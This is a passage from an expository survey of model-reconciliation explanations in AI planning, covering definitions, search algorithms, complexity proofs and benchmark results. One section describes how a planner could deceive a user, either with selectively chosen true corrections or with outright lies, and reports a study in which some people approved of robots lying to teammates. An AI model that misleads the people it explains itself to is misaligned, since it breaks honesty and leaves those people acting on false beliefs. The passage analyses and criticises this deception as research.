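| Plan patch | Not always | Not always | Not always | Yes | 3 |
| Model patch | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | 3 |
| Minimally complete | Yes | Yes | Not always | Often hard | 1 |
| Minimally monotonic | Yes | Yes | Yes | Often hard | 2 |

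For Fetch, the plan patch and the model patch are the same, because all three differences concern tucking or driving, and the plan includes both actions. In the dock example, the plan patch is empty for all four possible reasons the robot takes route B. If the atrium is blocked or the robot has an extra goal, the difference doesn't concern any action. If entering the atrium requires a badge or costs more than the technician thinks, the difference concerns an action that isn't in the plan. A robot often avoids a route because of a fact about that route, but a plan patch covers only the route the robot took. In later experiments, the researchers used a version that also covers the actions in one plan the user might expect. That version would include the badge requirement and the cost of entering the atrium.

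Sreedharan and colleagues count the plan patch as concise, but it can be long. In their 2017 tests on the Rover benchmark, the user's model had ten errors and the plan patches contained nine or ten corrections, when one or two would have been enough. How much shorter a minimal explanation is depends on the task. In a logistics benchmark where the user's model had five errors, even the smallest complete explanations needed four or five corrections.

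A minimally complete explanation is never larger than a minimally monotonic one, because every monotonic explanation is also complete. Both can take a long time to find, since the planner may have to check whether its plan is optimal in many possible versions of the user's model.

### Why it isn't enough to show that the plan works

Sometimes the robot's plan is better than the user thought possible. She may expect a nine-move route because she believes a wall blocks the way, when the wall has collapsed and the robot can get there in five. The planner seems to need only to tell her about the wall, because she should prefer the five-move route to her own best plan once she sees that it works.

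But a correction that makes one plan possible may make others possible too. Suppose a storeroom lies behind the wall, and she believes the robot could cut through the storeroom and arrive in four moves. This belief made no difference while she thought the wall was standing, because in her model the robot couldn't reach the storeroom. Once she knows about the gap, her model gives the robot's plan a cost of 5 and the storeroom route a cost of 4. The storeroom is actually full of rubble, so the planner has to tell her that too.

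Chakraborti and colleagues state as a general proposition that when the planner's plan is better than the one the user expected, an explanation must make the planner's plan feasible in her model, but this is not always enough. Other errors in her model may still make a third plan look better. The definition therefore compares the planner's plan with every alternative in the corrected model, not only with the one she first expected.

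A plan's feasibility needs no explanation once the robot has carried the plan out. If the robot has already driven through a corridor that the user thought was blocked, she can conclude that the corridor is open. Sreedharan and colleagues noticed this in people's explanations of plans, and suggest that an explanation given after the event could leave such facts out.

### Choosing between corrections

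People also leave most things out when they explain themselves. Chakraborti and colleagues take three properties of explanations from a survey of social science research on explanation by Tim Miller, a computer scientist. An explanation is contrastive if it explains why one thing happened rather than another, social if it is tailored to what the listener already believes, and selective if it includes only some of the possible reasons.

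Model reconciliation fits this description. After the corrections, the plan is at least as good as every alternative in the user's model, so the explanation implicitly contrasts it with all of them. The planner also starts from the user's beliefs and keeps the number of corrections small. In 2021, Sreedharan and colleagues wrote that, to the best of their knowledge, no other way of explaining plans had all three properties.

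Choosing an explanation by counting its corrections is fairly crude, though. Suppose the atrium is blocked and also requires a badge, and the technician knows neither fact. Either one would make route B the best in her model, so there are two minimally complete explanations, each with one correction, and the planner can't choose between them by counting. Both are also monotonic, since B remains the best route after she learns the other fact.

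They are quite different to the technician. If the planner mentions only the blockage, she will expect the robot to use the atrium as soon as someone clears it, and she will be surprised again when it stays away because it has no badge. Monotonicity guarantees that today's plan will stay optimal in her model as she learns more about today's task, but not that tomorrow's plan will make sense to her.

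Chakraborti and colleagues acknowledged in 2017 that they gave every correction equal importance. Their reply is that the planner can attach a weight $w(d)$ to each difference $d$ and look for the complete explanation with the lowest total,

$$\sum_{d \in E} w(d),$$

without changing the search procedure. The lightest explanation may then be longer than the shortest one. If the user has seen a video of a Fetch driving with its arm out, the tuck rule may be hard for her to accept. Give it a weight of 3 and the other two facts a weight of 1 each. The crouch rule and the side effect now weigh 2 together, so they beat the tuck rule alone.

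This answers the objection formally but leaves open where the weights come from. A program can count the corrections, although in the 2021 paper Sreedharan and colleagues call that number only "a useful proxy or first approximation" for how complex an explanation is, which seems about right. Weights are harder to set because they depend on what a particular person finds easy to understand or important to know, and someone would have to learn that from people.

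### Users who don't plan perfectly

Even a well-chosen correction gives the user only a premise, and the definition assumes that she reasons as well as the planner does. A Fetch user who is told the tuck rule still has to work out that no other plan has a lower cost than the robot's.

The authors reply to this in several ways. One is the margin mentioned earlier:

$$|C(\pi, M_E) - C^*_{M_E}| < \delta.$$

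Another option is to suppose that the user has in mind any of the $K$ lowest-cost plans, where $K$ is a chosen number. In their book, Sreedharan and colleagues add that explanations based on an assumption of perfect rationality have still proved useful in studies. They say one could also replace the cost comparison with a more realistic measure of what people expect and keep the basic algorithms mostly the same.

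The margin can make explanations too short, because an action's cost in the user's model is a poor guide to what happens if she skips it. With $\delta = 2$, the Fetch user needs no explanation, because the robot's plan costs only 1 more than hers. She will accept the tuck as a small waste of time. But if she is steering the robot, she may skip the tuck because it seems unnecessary, and the robot may fall over.

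If a user has the right model but still can't see that the plan is optimal, the book suggests answering specific questions, simplifying the problem, or showing her an example. If she asks why the robot didn't take a certain action, the planner can construct a plan that includes the action and point out that it costs more. The book acknowledges that this doesn't prove that every plan with that action costs more. Still, it may be more convincing than a correct list of premises. A systematic treatment would need an accurate model of how people reason, which the authors say the field is still far from having.

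*Explainable Planning for Hybrid Systems* questions whether optimality should be the test, and so do Besch and colleagues. They object that many methods explain only why a plan is optimal and assume the planner already knows the user's model. A person who needs a robot arm to drink from a cup can't be expected to dictate everything she believes about the arm first. Their system starts from her question instead, and it explains a difference between her model and the planner's whether or not that difference affects the choice of plan. This is more practical for a user who just wants to know why the robot can't see her cup, but it doesn't guarantee that she will have no better plan in mind after the explanation.

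### Misleading someone with true statements

A planner that looks for the smallest explanation deliberately leaves some of the user's false beliefs uncorrected. Chakraborti and Kambhampati point out in *(How) Can AI Bots Lie?* that the user may then act on those beliefs. In their example, a commander asks a robot for a photo of a swimming pool and can't see why it plans to go through the pump room when there are direct paths from the engine room. The robot tells him about two piles of rubble, and he accepts the plan. Later he hears that a wall beside the pool has collapsed and, not knowing that this way is blocked too, asks why the robot didn't come in through it.

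The robot could have prevented the second question by giving a different pair of corrections, which would have explained the plan and kept it optimal after he learned about the wall. When several explanations are equally short, it makes sense to prefer a monotonic one.

Leaving things out can do more harm than this. Suppose that in the planner's model it costs 6 to enter the atrium, 8 to enter the canteen, and 2 to make any other move. Route A then costs 8 and route B costs 12, so A is better. The technician thinks every move costs 2, so in her model A costs 4 and B costs 6, and she also prefers A. Someone who wants the robot to go through the canteen for other reasons tells her only the true cost of entering the atrium. Although everything she has been told is true, A now costs 8 in her model and B still costs 6, so the worse route looks better to her.

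The definition of an explanation excludes this case only because it requires the plan to be optimal in the planner's model. Requiring each correction to be true would not exclude it. Monotonicity would, since B stops looking best once she learns what the canteen costs. A plan can have a monotonic explanation only if it is optimal in the planner's model, because it must stay optimal after every further true correction, including the last, which makes the user's model the same as the planner's.

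People have trouble identifying this sort of deception in ordinary conversation. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong? (2026)* examined conversations in which people or language models tried to persuade someone of an answer. Judges agreed less about which statements were true but misleading than about any other category, scoring 0.36 and 0.44 on two scales where 1 means full agreement. Only 51 of 3,563 conversations contained such statements without any false ones. A planner should be easier to check, because its own model and its estimate of the user's model are both written down. An auditor can list the differences the planner left out and test whether any of them would invalidate the explanation. The reliability of this test depends on how accurate the planner's estimate is.

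### What changes if corrections can be false

The designers choose to require that corrections agree with the planner's model. Without this rule, the same method can produce lies. In the swimming-pool example, the robot could falsely say that there is no door between the engine room and the pool, or that rubble blocks the door. Either statement would justify the route with one correction instead of two.

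Chakraborti and Kambhampati call the denial of the door a lie of omission because it removes something from the user's model that is in the planner's model. Inventing the rubble is a lie of commission. Most people would use "omission" to mean saying nothing, so the term may be confusing here. Whether a statement is a denial or an invention can depend on how the model is written, since a closed passage might appear as a missing door or as an added obstacle.

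Allowing false corrections greatly enlarges the set of models the planner could try to give the user. When the blocked atrium is the only difference, a truthful planner can either correct it or leave it, which gives two possible models. If the planner may change any of the 184 statements counted earlier for that small task, there are $2^{184}$, or more than $10^{55}$. Telling the truth might therefore be computationally easier, as Sreedharan and colleagues suggest in their book, but not necessarily in every case. The larger set also contains more models that would justify the plan, and a program that tries single changes first may find a lie that needs one change before it finds a truthful explanation that needs several.

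With unrestricted corrections, the planner can also adjust the user's model until almost any plan looks optimal, so the plan no longer has to be good. Chakraborti and Kambhampati therefore drop the planner's model from the definition and call what remains persuasion.

The usual argument for letting a planner lie in its explanations is that a lie may be shorter, and rescuers may have little time or bandwidth. Chakraborti and Kambhampati (2019), in *(When) Can AI Bots Lie?*, asked 147 people recruited online to imagine a teammate puzzled by a winding route. The true explanation would have to list every pile of rubble, while saying that one door is blocked would be false but quicker. When the teammate was a robot, about 60% approved of the lie. People were less positive when the lie was told to a human, whether by a person or by a robot, and in those cases the approval disappeared once they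 heard that the teammate would find out. The book later cites this research as a sign that lay users are open to machines that deceive for the good of the team. That overstates the result for white lies in explanations, because the clearest support was for lying to a machine.

Participants in the same study also considered a better option, telling the teammate that the left and right parts of the building have no connection in the upper half of the map. This is true and about as short as the lie, though it isn't how the planner worked out the route. Among participants who imagined speaking to a human teammate, only 15% objected to this explanation and more than half approved. So part of the case for lying comes from assuming that a true explanation must be a list of elementary corrections, when a summary in broader terms can be both true and short.

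A lie also leaves the user worse informed than silence does. A commander who hears that a usable door is blocked may send a medic the long way round. Chakraborti and Kambhampati compare the planner to a doctor who knows more than the patient. Ancient medical advice encouraged doctors to conceal most things from patients, but support for this has declined, and courts have held doctors responsible for what they left unsaid. Chakraborti and Kambhampati cite a 2004 British case that went against a surgeon who had not warned a patient of a 1–2% risk of paralysis. For planners, they recommend either avoiding deception altogether or getting people's consent to it in advance, which they expect to affect how those people deal with the planner from then on.

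## Computing the smallest sufficient correction

The Fetch user lacked three facts, so a table of eight rows was enough to find her smallest explanation. With ten missing facts, the table would have $2^{10} = 1{,}024$ rows. To fill in each row, the planner has to solve a planning problem to find the lowest cost of any plan in that version of the user's model. Methods for computing explanations try to skip most rows or fill each one in faster.

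### Searching through models

An ordinary planner searches through states of the world, one action at a time. In 2017, Chakraborti and colleagues wrote a program that searches through versions of the user's model, one correction at a time. It starts with the user's model as it stands and repeats four steps:

1. Take the untested model with the fewest corrections.
2. Solve the planning problem in that model to find the lowest cost.
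3. If the planner's plan has that cost too, stop and return the corrections made so far.
4. Otherwise, make one further correction in every possible way, and put each resulting model in the queue unless the search has already tested it.

The search tests models with one correction before models with two, so the first model in which the robot's plan is optimal gives a minimally complete explanation. For Fetch, the search starts with the user's original model, where the plan is not optimal. It then queues three models with one correction each, and ends after two to four tests in total, depending on when it reaches the model with the tuck rule.

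Chakraborti and colleagues added a rule for choosing which of several equally small sets of corrections to test first. Suppose the robot's plan $\pi$ is not yet optimal in the current model because another plan, $\pi'$, costs less. A plan's cost depends only on its own actions, the starting state and the goal, so correcting an action that appears in neither plan changes neither cost. If only such corrections were made, $\pi'$ would still cost less. At least one of the missing corrections must therefore concern an action in $\pi$ or $\pi'$, so the search tries those first.

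As written, the rule considers only actions. That was enough for the experiments, where the models differed only in their actions, but in the dock example the technician may not know that the atrium is blocked. A program for such cases would also have to treat facts about the starting state and the goal as relevant.

### Searching backwards for stable explanations

After a minimally monotonic explanation, the plan must remain optimal whatever further true corrections the user receives, so finding one model in which the plan is optimal isn't enough. Chakraborti and colleagues start from the planner's own model and put the user's errors back in. They look for the largest set of errors in which no combination stops the plan from being optimal. The explanation corrects all the other errors.

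With Fetch, the search starts from a model containing all three facts and removes them one at a time. The plan is still optimal when only the tuck rule or only the crouch rule is missing. Without the side effect, the plan fails, because driving requires the robot to crouch and nothing in the plan makes it do so. The search can then discard the other three models that lack the side effect without testing them, because it rules out any set of errors that contains a harmful set. That leaves the model that lacks both the tuck rule and the crouch rule, where the tuck looks unnecessary and the plan is not optimal. The user can therefore safely keep one error, about either tucking or crouching, and the planner has to correct the other two.

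With this pruning, the search expanded only 128, 64, 32 and 32 models in four BlocksWorld problems, in which a robot arm restacks blocks. Each user's model had ten errors, giving 1,024 possible models. In the main experiment, the smallest stable explanations for the four BlocksWorld problems had 3, 4, 5 and 5 corrections, so the user could keep 7, 6, 5 and 5 errors. Those errors have $2^7$, $2^6$, $2^5$ and $2^5$ combinations, exactly the numbers of models expanded, so the search seems to have gone through every combination of harmless errors and almost nothing else. It would therefore be slowest when the explanation is shortest, since a user who needs only one correction out of ten has nine harmless errors, which have 512 combinations.

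### Replacing the optimality test

Solving a planning problem for every model takes most of the time, so Chakraborti and colleagues also tried a quicker test. It accepts a set of corrections if three conditions hold in the corrected model:

- The planner's plan reaches the goal.
- The plan costs less than it did in the user's original model, or the plan she expected no longer works.
- Every action in the plan produces something that a later action or the goal needs.

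None of these conditions requires a search for a better plan. The third is necessary for optimality, because removing an action that contributes nothing would give a lower-cost plan. But the three together don't guarantee optimality. In the earlier example of two blocked corridors, suppose the commander expects the robot to use the east one. Once she learns that the east corridor is blocked, the robot's longer route works, the route she expected does not, and each move in the robot's route leads to the next. This passes the test as an explanation, although the west corridor still looks better to her.

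### The first experiments

Chakraborti and colleagues tested these methods on four problems from each of three standard benchmarks: BlocksWorld, Rover (planetary exploration) and Logistics (parcel delivery). They created each simulated user's model by deleting random preconditions and effects from the planner's actions, so it never contained a rule that the planner's model lacked.

| Benchmark | Errors in the user's model | Smallest complete explanation | Time (seconds) | Smallest monotonic explanation | Time (seconds) |
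|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BlocksWorld | 10 | 2–3 corrections | 12–127 | 3–5 corrections | 305–1,101 |
| Rover | 10 | 1–2 corrections | 13–105 | 1–2 corrections | 2,018–3,801 |
| Logistics | 5 | 4–5 corrections | 71–100 | 4–5 corrections | 9–14 |

The times for finding monotonic explanations fit the pattern of harmless errors. The slowest problem, a Rover problem that needed only one correction, took 3,801 seconds. In Logistics, where almost every error mattered, the backward search soon ran out of errors it could put back and finished well before the forward search.

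Trying relevant corrections first cut the forward search time by 29% to 66% in BlocksWorld, but made little difference in Rover or Logistics. The quicker test saved almost no time in BlocksWorld and Rover, where it found explanations of the same size as the exact method. On two Logistics problems, it finished in 36 seconds instead of 95 to 100, but returned only three corrections. The smallest complete explanation had five, so those three cannot have made the plan optimal.

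In a separate test on BlocksWorld, the researchers increased the number of errors from three to ten. The time for the exact forward search rose from 2.2 to 48.4 seconds on one problem, and from 18.5 to 6,803.6 seconds, almost two hours, on another. The number of possible models grew 128-fold, while the search time grew 22-fold on the first problem and about 370-fold on the second. The number of errors alone is a poor predictor of search time, since the BlocksWorld problems in the table also had ten errors and took about two minutes at most. Search time also depends on how many of the errors need correcting, because the search has to check all the smaller sets of corrections first.

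### How hard the problem is in principle

These results came from one program, and a better one might have avoided the growth. *On the Computational Complexity of Model Reconciliations* (Sreedharan, Bercher and Kambhampati, 2022) works out how hard the problem is for any program.

Some versions of it are trivial. An explanation always exists, and listing all the differences takes time proportional to the size of the models. The hard question is whether there is an explanation with exactly $k$ corrections. (To find the smallest, one asks this for $k = 0$, then 1, and so on.) In symbols, a yes means that

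$$\exists E \;\; \forall \pi' \text{ shorter than } \pi: \quad \pi' \text{ fails in } M_E,$$

where $E$ contains $k$ true corrections and $\pi$ itself works in $M_E$. In words, there is a correction such that no shorter plan works.

The difficulty comes from requiring that there is a set of $k$ corrections after which no shorter plan exists. When the answer to a problem in the class NP is yes, it can be proved with a short piece of evidence that is quick to check. For example, showing ten moves that complete a delivery proves that it can be made in ten moves. Here, showing someone the $k$ corrections isn't enough, because she would still have to rule out every shorter plan. Problems with this structure, where something must exist that withstands every challenge and each challenge is quick to check, form a class written $\Sigma_2^p$. Sreedharan and colleagues proved that the explanation problem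 is $\Sigma_2^p$-complete, meaning that it belongs to the class and every other problem in the class can be translated into it efficiently.

The membership proof encodes the whole question as one logical formula. One group of variables selects the corrections, a second describes the execution of $\pi$, and a third describes a possible shorter plan. The values of the correction variables determine whether each disputed statement about the task applies.

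The other half of the proof starts from the problem of deciding whether one group of true-or-false variables can be set so that a given formula is true however a second group is set. Sreedharan and colleagues turn any such problem into a pair of planning models. Corrections to the user's model set the first group of variables. The plan to be explained is long and always reaches the goal. A shorter plan can set the second group in any way, but it reaches the goal only if the formula is false. The long plan is therefore optimal exactly when no setting of the second group makes the formula false. The two models differ only in their starting states, so the difficulty doesn't come from disagreements about how actions work.

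The proof assumes the simple STRIPS notation, with every action costing 1 and both models using the same fluents and action names. It also assumes that the planner knows the user's model and already has an optimal plan. Under these assumptions, finding the smallest explanation for the plan is easier in the worst case than finding out whether a task has any plan at all, unless some widely believed conjectures in complexity theory are false. It is easier because the existing plan limits the length of the alternatives, as it does when checking whether a plan is optimal. Sreedharan and colleagues concede that this comparison is not quite fair, since explaining is the harder problem if both get the same limit on plan length.

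The theorem is about worst cases, so we can conclude little from it about a robot with a handful of possible routes. If the same conjectures hold, no method is fast in every case. The formula in the first half of the proof suggests a practical approach, giving the problem to existing programs that solve logical formulas.

### Explanations as missing premises

Researchers had begun doing this before the theorem. *On the Relationship Between KR Approaches for Explainable Planning* (Vasileiou, Yeoh and Son, 2020) describes a planning task with $n$ steps as a set of logical statements. The statements use a variable for each fluent and each action at each step. One statement might be "if the robot drives at step 3, its arm is tucked at step 3". Other statements require that nothing changes unless an action changes it, and that only one action happens at a time.

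A plan then works if its steps are consistent with all the statements and the goal is true at step $n$. It is optimal if, in addition, the statements logically imply

$$\neg g_0 \wedge \neg g_1 \wedge \dots \wedge \neg g_{n-1},$$

where $g_t$ means that the goal is true at step $t$. The planner's statements imply this and the user's don't. An explanation is a set of premises that she lacks and needs in order to draw the conclusion.

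Vasileiou, Previti and Yeoh (2021), in *On Exploiting Hitting Sets for Model Reconciliation*, find the smallest such set by learning from each failed attempt. Suppose a robot has neither a badge nor a key, so it takes a long route to a room. The user doesn't know four facts:

- E: the east door requires a badge.
- W: the west door requires a badge.
- K: the west door also requires a key.
- C: the cellar door requires a key, though the cellar leads nowhere useful.

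The program first tries making no corrections and finds that a shorter route is still open. It then adds as many corrections as it can while leaving some shorter route open. It can add W, K and C, because the east door still gives a shorter route, but adding E as well would close that route. So every sufficient explanation must include E. The program records E as a one-item list, then proposes the smallest hitting set, which is the smallest set that contains at least one item from each list so far.

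| Round | Lists so far | Proposed corrections | Shorter route still open | New list |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | None | None | East or west | E |
| 2 | E | E | West | W, K |
| 3 | E; W, K | E and W | None | – |

The third proposal is sufficient, and it is as small as possible because any explanation must contain an item from each list. The cellar door never appears in a list, so the program never proposes it. The 2017 search, without its relevance rule, would test the original model, all four single corrections and at least one pair before succeeding. This comparison slightly overstates the new method's advantage, since building each list takes several logical checks, but programs for such checks are very fast.

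Vasileiou and colleagues compared the two methods on twelve problems from the same three benchmarks, with a limit of 1,500 seconds. When they deleted one precondition or one effect from each action in the user's model, both methods usually took a few seconds or less. When they deleted several of each, the 2017 search ran out of time on all twelve problems, while the hitting-set method solved them in 0.2 to 136.5 seconds. When they deleted every precondition, the 2017 search took 271 seconds on one Logistics problem and the hitting-set method took 0.2. The 2017 search was faster on the largest BlocksWorld problem when each action was missing one precondition and one effect, taking 9.5 seconds against 125.

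In their 2022 paper on complexity, Sreedharan and colleagues objected that the newer method does not solve quite the same problem. It mainly adds statements to the user's beliefs, and it removes a belief only if that belief contradicts the planner's statements. A false belief need not contradict them. Suppose the user thinks that ringing a bell opens a door. As long as nobody rings the bell, her belief and the planner's statements can all be true, so the method may leave her belief in place, and she would still think she could take the short route through the door.

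They also objected that the method makes sure the plan works before making sure it is optimal. When two equally short corrections would make the plan work for the user, the program may choose one that also makes a lower-cost alternative possible, and then it needs further corrections. Both are sound objections to the guarantee of a smallest explanation. The 2021 experiments were unlikely to reveal the first problem, because the simulated users lacked some true beliefs but had no invented ones.

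### A contest between a leader and a follower

The formula "there is a correction such that no shorter plan works" can also be read as a contest in which one side proposes corrections and the other looks for a shorter plan. In 2026, Sreedharan and Bercher used this reading to translate the whole problem into Stackelberg planning, a two-agent form of planning that other researchers had developed for problems such as computer security. The leader acts first, and the follower then tries to reach a goal from the resulting state. The leader wins if the follower cannot reach it.

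The translation uses the rewriting from earlier in which the two models differ only in their starting states. It makes two copies of the user's starting state and gives the leader $k$ tokens. A contest over the dock example would go like this:

1. The leader spends a token to correct one fact in both copies, such as "the atrium is clear".
2. The leader announces that it has finished correcting and carries out the robot's plan, the three moves of route B, in the first copy.
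3. The follower checks the first copy. If any step of the plan was impossible, or the plan missed the goal, the follower wins.
4. Otherwise, the follower looks for a plan of at most two moves in the second copy, and wins if it finds one.

With the atrium blocked, the follower has no such plan, so the leader's correction is an explanation. If the leader had corrected nothing, the follower would have taken route A, which needs only two moves. Sreedharan and Bercher prove that the leader can win if and only if there is an explanation with at most $k$ corrections.

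Their second translation replaces the follower with random outcomes. In fully observable non-deterministic planning, or FOND, an action can have several possible outcomes, and the planner looks for a strategy that reaches the goal whichever occurs. Here the strategy applies the corrections, then the robot's plan, then a series of random steps, one fewer than the plan has. Each random step has one outcome for every action in the task, so together they cover every sequence of that length. The strategy succeeds only if the robot's plan worked and the random sequence did not reach the robot's goal. Since it must succeed for every random sequence, its corrections must rule out every shorter plan.

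FOND planning is harder than Stackelberg planning in the worst case, but researchers have worked on it for longer and have better programs for it. Sreedharan and Bercher tested which of these matters more in practice. They took five tasks from each of four benchmarks and made five user models for each task by adding or deleting five random facts about the starting state. Each of the 100 resulting problems had a 30-minute limit. They compared both translations with the hitting-set program and with the model search from 2017, run without its relevance rule.

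| Benchmark (25 problems each) | Stackelberg | FOND | Hitting sets | Model search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BlocksWorld | 25 (5.2 s) | 10 (278 s) | 25 (2.5 s) | 25 (12.7 s) |
| Driverlog | 25 (13.6 s) | 3 (6.8 s) | 25 (128 s) | 25 (14.0 s) |
| Rover | 25 (12.7 s) | 0 | 15 (24.4 s) | 25 (8.3 s) |
| Zenotravel | 25 (189 s) | 5 (0.2 s) | 5 (130 s) | 25 (25.3 s) |
| Total solved | 100 | 18 | 70 | 100 |

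The figures in brackets are average times for the problems each method solved, so a low time beside a low count means only that the method solved the easy problems. The Stackelberg translation is clearly better than the FOND translation. When there are thousands of possible actions, each random step in the FOND translation has thousands of outcomes, and the better programs don't make up for that.

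Surprisingly, the old model search solved every task, and on 10 of the 20 it was faster on average than the Stackelberg translation. On the largest Zenotravel task (planning flights for passengers), it took about 50 seconds, compared with 328 for the translation. Much of the translation's time probably comes from giving the follower a separate copy of each of the task's 12,512 possible actions for each step it may take. The hitting-set program very likely has a similar problem, because its logical description needs variables for every action at every step.

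Sreedharan and Bercher call existing methods "woefully inadequate" in their introduction, but the old search did well on this benchmark. They suggest that this was because the explanations were short, averaging between 1 and 3.6 corrections. A simpler reason is that with five differences, there are at most 32 versions of the user's model to test. In 2017 the search had serious difficulty with ten differences, more than this benchmark ever includes. The results show that the older method copes well with a user who is wrong about a few facts, even in a large task. Which method would be best for a user who is wrong about many things remains untested, though the alternatives should do better there.

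They also present the problem as $\Sigma_2^p$-complete for the richer notation that their translations need, which includes implications and conditional effects. Elsewhere in the paper, though, they describe only its hardness as settled, meaning that it is at least as hard as every other problem in the class.

### When no program can check optimality

All these methods must determine whether a shorter or lower-cost plan exists. For a classical task this can be slow, but it is always possible in principle. In hybrid systems, which have continuously changing quantities, optimal planning is undecidable, so a model search could never finish testing its first model.

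One way around this is to explain only that a plan works, which Vasileiou, Yeoh and Son treat as a separate problem for users who don't much care whether the plan is the best. Another is to extend the logic. *A Logic-Based Explanation Generation Framework for Classical and Hybrid Planning Problems* (Vasileiou, Yeoh and colleagues, 2022) uses formulas that combine true-or-false variables with arithmetic, so a premise can describe an amount of fuel as well as whether a door is open.

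*Explainable Planning for Hybrid Systems* takes up a related question: why is there no plan at all? In its main example, a warehouse robot has to carry a box to a certain cell of the floor. The user thinks this is possible. She doesn't know that an obstacle blocks one of the cells, or that spilled oil makes the robot use up its battery twice as fast in others. The method goes through the routes she might have in mind, up to a maximum length, and deals with each one in turn:

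1. It ignores the battery and checks whether the planner's map contains the same route. If not, it tells the user about the first move that is impossible and removes that move from her map.
2. If the route exists, it brings the battery back in and checks whether the route works in the user's own model. If it doesn't, there is nothing to explain.
3. If the route works for her, it checks the battery in the planner's model. Since the task has no solution there, the check must fail, and the method extracts a minimal set of conflicting constraints to show where and why.

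For one route, the conflict lies in two oily cells where the battery runs out, just before the charging station. Each check covers a single route of fixed length, and its quantities obey linear constraints, so a standard optimisation program can always carry it out. Limiting the length avoids the undecidability, but it also means the method can't assess longer routes.

In tests on the warehouse and on a system that controls a water level, explaining why one plan fails took 0.2 seconds on average, while going through all of the user's possible plans took 1,387 seconds. The method could discard about 44% of the plans in the warehouse and 72% in the water system without an explanation. It keeps the reason for each failed plan as small as it can but does not minimise the total number of corrections, so a user with many plans in mind may have to hear many corrections.

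The same idea could in principle justify a plan as well as the lack of one. A ten-step plan is the shortest if the task has no solution in nine steps or fewer, and both the hitting-set method and the Stackelberg follower treat optimality in classical planning this way. This works if the user wants the fewest steps, but it may not if she wants the robot to arrive as early as possible, because a faster plan could have any number of steps.

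## Explaining when the user's beliefs are uncertain or less detailed

The methods described so far compare the planner's model with the user's, but a planner usually has only its own. Researchers have mostly dealt with this by making assumptions. *On Generating Monolithic and Model Reconciling Explanations in Probabilistic Scenarios* (2024) lists the usual ones, including that the planner has an approximation of the user's model. At worst this approximation could be empty, though in practice a planner might build one from past interactions.

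Past interactions may not help much in estimating a user's beliefs. In their book, Sreedharan and colleagues note that watching people do a task doesn't reveal the model they attribute to the planner. For example, watching a technician walk through the atrium to the lab every morning doesn't show how she thinks a robot should get there. Ho and Tran (2022) point out in *On Model Reconciliation* that a user may also revise her beliefs without the robot's knowledge, so an estimate can go out of date.

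### Possible beliefs and their probabilities

One response is to keep track of several models she might hold. In their 2021 paper, Sreedharan and colleagues do this with an annotated model, which separates the statements the user definitely believes from those she possibly believes. Each possible statement $f$ has a probability $p(f)$. Choosing which of the possible statements she really believes gives one ordinary planning model, so $k$ possible statements stand for $2^k$ models. The likelihood of a particular model $M_i$ is

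$$L(M_i) = \prod_{f \in M_i} p(f) \prod_{f \notin M_i} (1 - p(f)),$$

where $f$ ranges over the possible statements only.

An explanation $E$ may work in some of these models and fail in others. Its robustness is the total likelihood of the models in which it works:

$$R(E) = \sum_{i \,:\, \pi \text{ is optimal in } M_i \text{ after } E} L(M_i).$$

Suppose the atrium on the dock robot's route A is blocked and requires a badge, so the robot takes route B. There is a 0.6 probability that the technician knows about the blockage and, independently, a 0.3 probability that she knows about the badge rule. Knowing either fact is enough for her to think B is the best route.

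| What she already knows | Probability | Does B look best if the robot says nothing? | And if it says "the atrium is blocked"? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both facts | 0.6 × 0.3 = 0.18 | Yes | Yes |
| Only the blockage | 0.6 × 0.7 = 0.42 | Yes | Yes |
| Only the badge rule | 0.4 × 0.3 = 0.12 | Yes | Yes |
| Neither | 0.4 × 0.7 = 0.28 | No | Yes |
| Robustness | | 0.72 | 1 |

The formula multiplies probabilities, so the figure of 0.72 is correct only if knowing one fact is independent of knowing the other. People often learn related facts together, for example by walking past a barrier with a sign about badges on it. The probability that saying nothing works is 0.6 if everyone who knows the badge rule also knows about the blockage, and 0.9 if nobody knows both.

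An explanation with a robustness of 1 works whatever these numbers are, as long as the list of possible beliefs is complete. If the technician also thinks the canteen is closed, and the planner hasn't allowed for that, the message about the atrium will leave her thinking the robot can't reach the lab.

### One explanation for every possible model

Sreedharan and colleagues call an explanation conformant if its robustness is 1. In the dock example, mentioning the badge rule instead of the blockage would also be conformant. The planner can use the probabilities to choose between the two. The technician is half as likely to know about the badge rule already as about the blockage, so the rule is more likely to be new to her.

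Longer conformant explanations often include things the user already knows. In a search-and-rescue example with four uncertain facts, which give 16 possible models, the explanation had three corrections. The commander already knew one of them, that the robot needs its hand to clear rubble. Sreedharan and colleagues worry that this redundancy annoys people and makes them trust the robot less.

Finding a separate explanation for each possible model wouldn't solve the problem, because the explanations can conflict. For example, a Fetch user who knows none of the three facts about driving needs to hear the tuck rule, while one who already knows the crouch rule needs to hear that tucking also lowers the torso. Neither correction works for both users.

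If the planner has a list of every point on which the user might be wrong, but no information about which of them she has right, it must give a monotonic explanation, meaning one that works whatever other true facts she knows. For Fetch, such an explanation takes two corrections instead of one.

The search only needs to test two models at each step, which is faster than testing all 16. The most permissive model, $M_{max}$, includes every possible starting fact and every possible effect that makes a fluent true. It leaves out every possible effect that makes a fluent false, along with all possible preconditions and goals. The least permissive model, $M_{min}$, is the reverse. Any plan that works in one of the possible models also works in $M_{max}$, and any plan that works in $M_{min}$ works in all of them.

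The planner therefore checks that its plan $\pi$ works in $M_{min}$ and is optimal in $M_{max}$. If so, then for every possible model $M_i$,

$$C^*_{M_{max}} \leq C^*_{M_i} \leq C(\pi, M_i) = C(\pi, M_{max}) = C^*_{M_{max}}.$$

The first inequality holds because $M_{max}$ allows every plan that $M_i$ allows. The plan costs the same in both models because it works in both and its actions have known costs. All the terms must then be equal, so $\pi$ is optimal in $M_i$. Since $M_{max}$ and $M_{min}$ are themselves possible models, the test never rejects an explanation that works in every possible model.

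In the dock example, $M_{max}$ has a clear atrium and no badge rule. If the robot says nothing, B is not optimal in that model, because A costs 4 and B costs 6. Mentioning the blockage makes B optimal in $M_{max}$, and it works in $M_{min}$ too.

Sreedharan and colleagues compared this shortcut with running the basic search on each possible model in turn.

| Number of possible models | 2 | 4 | 8 | 16 |
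|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each model in turn (seconds) | 11.0 | 41.7 | 195.8 | 936.3 |
| Shortcut (seconds) | 11.1 | 37.0 | 117.3 | 291.9 |

The shortcut saves no time with two possible models, but with 16 it is about three times as fast. It still slows down as the uncertainty grows, probably because there are more corrections to try.

### Asking before explaining

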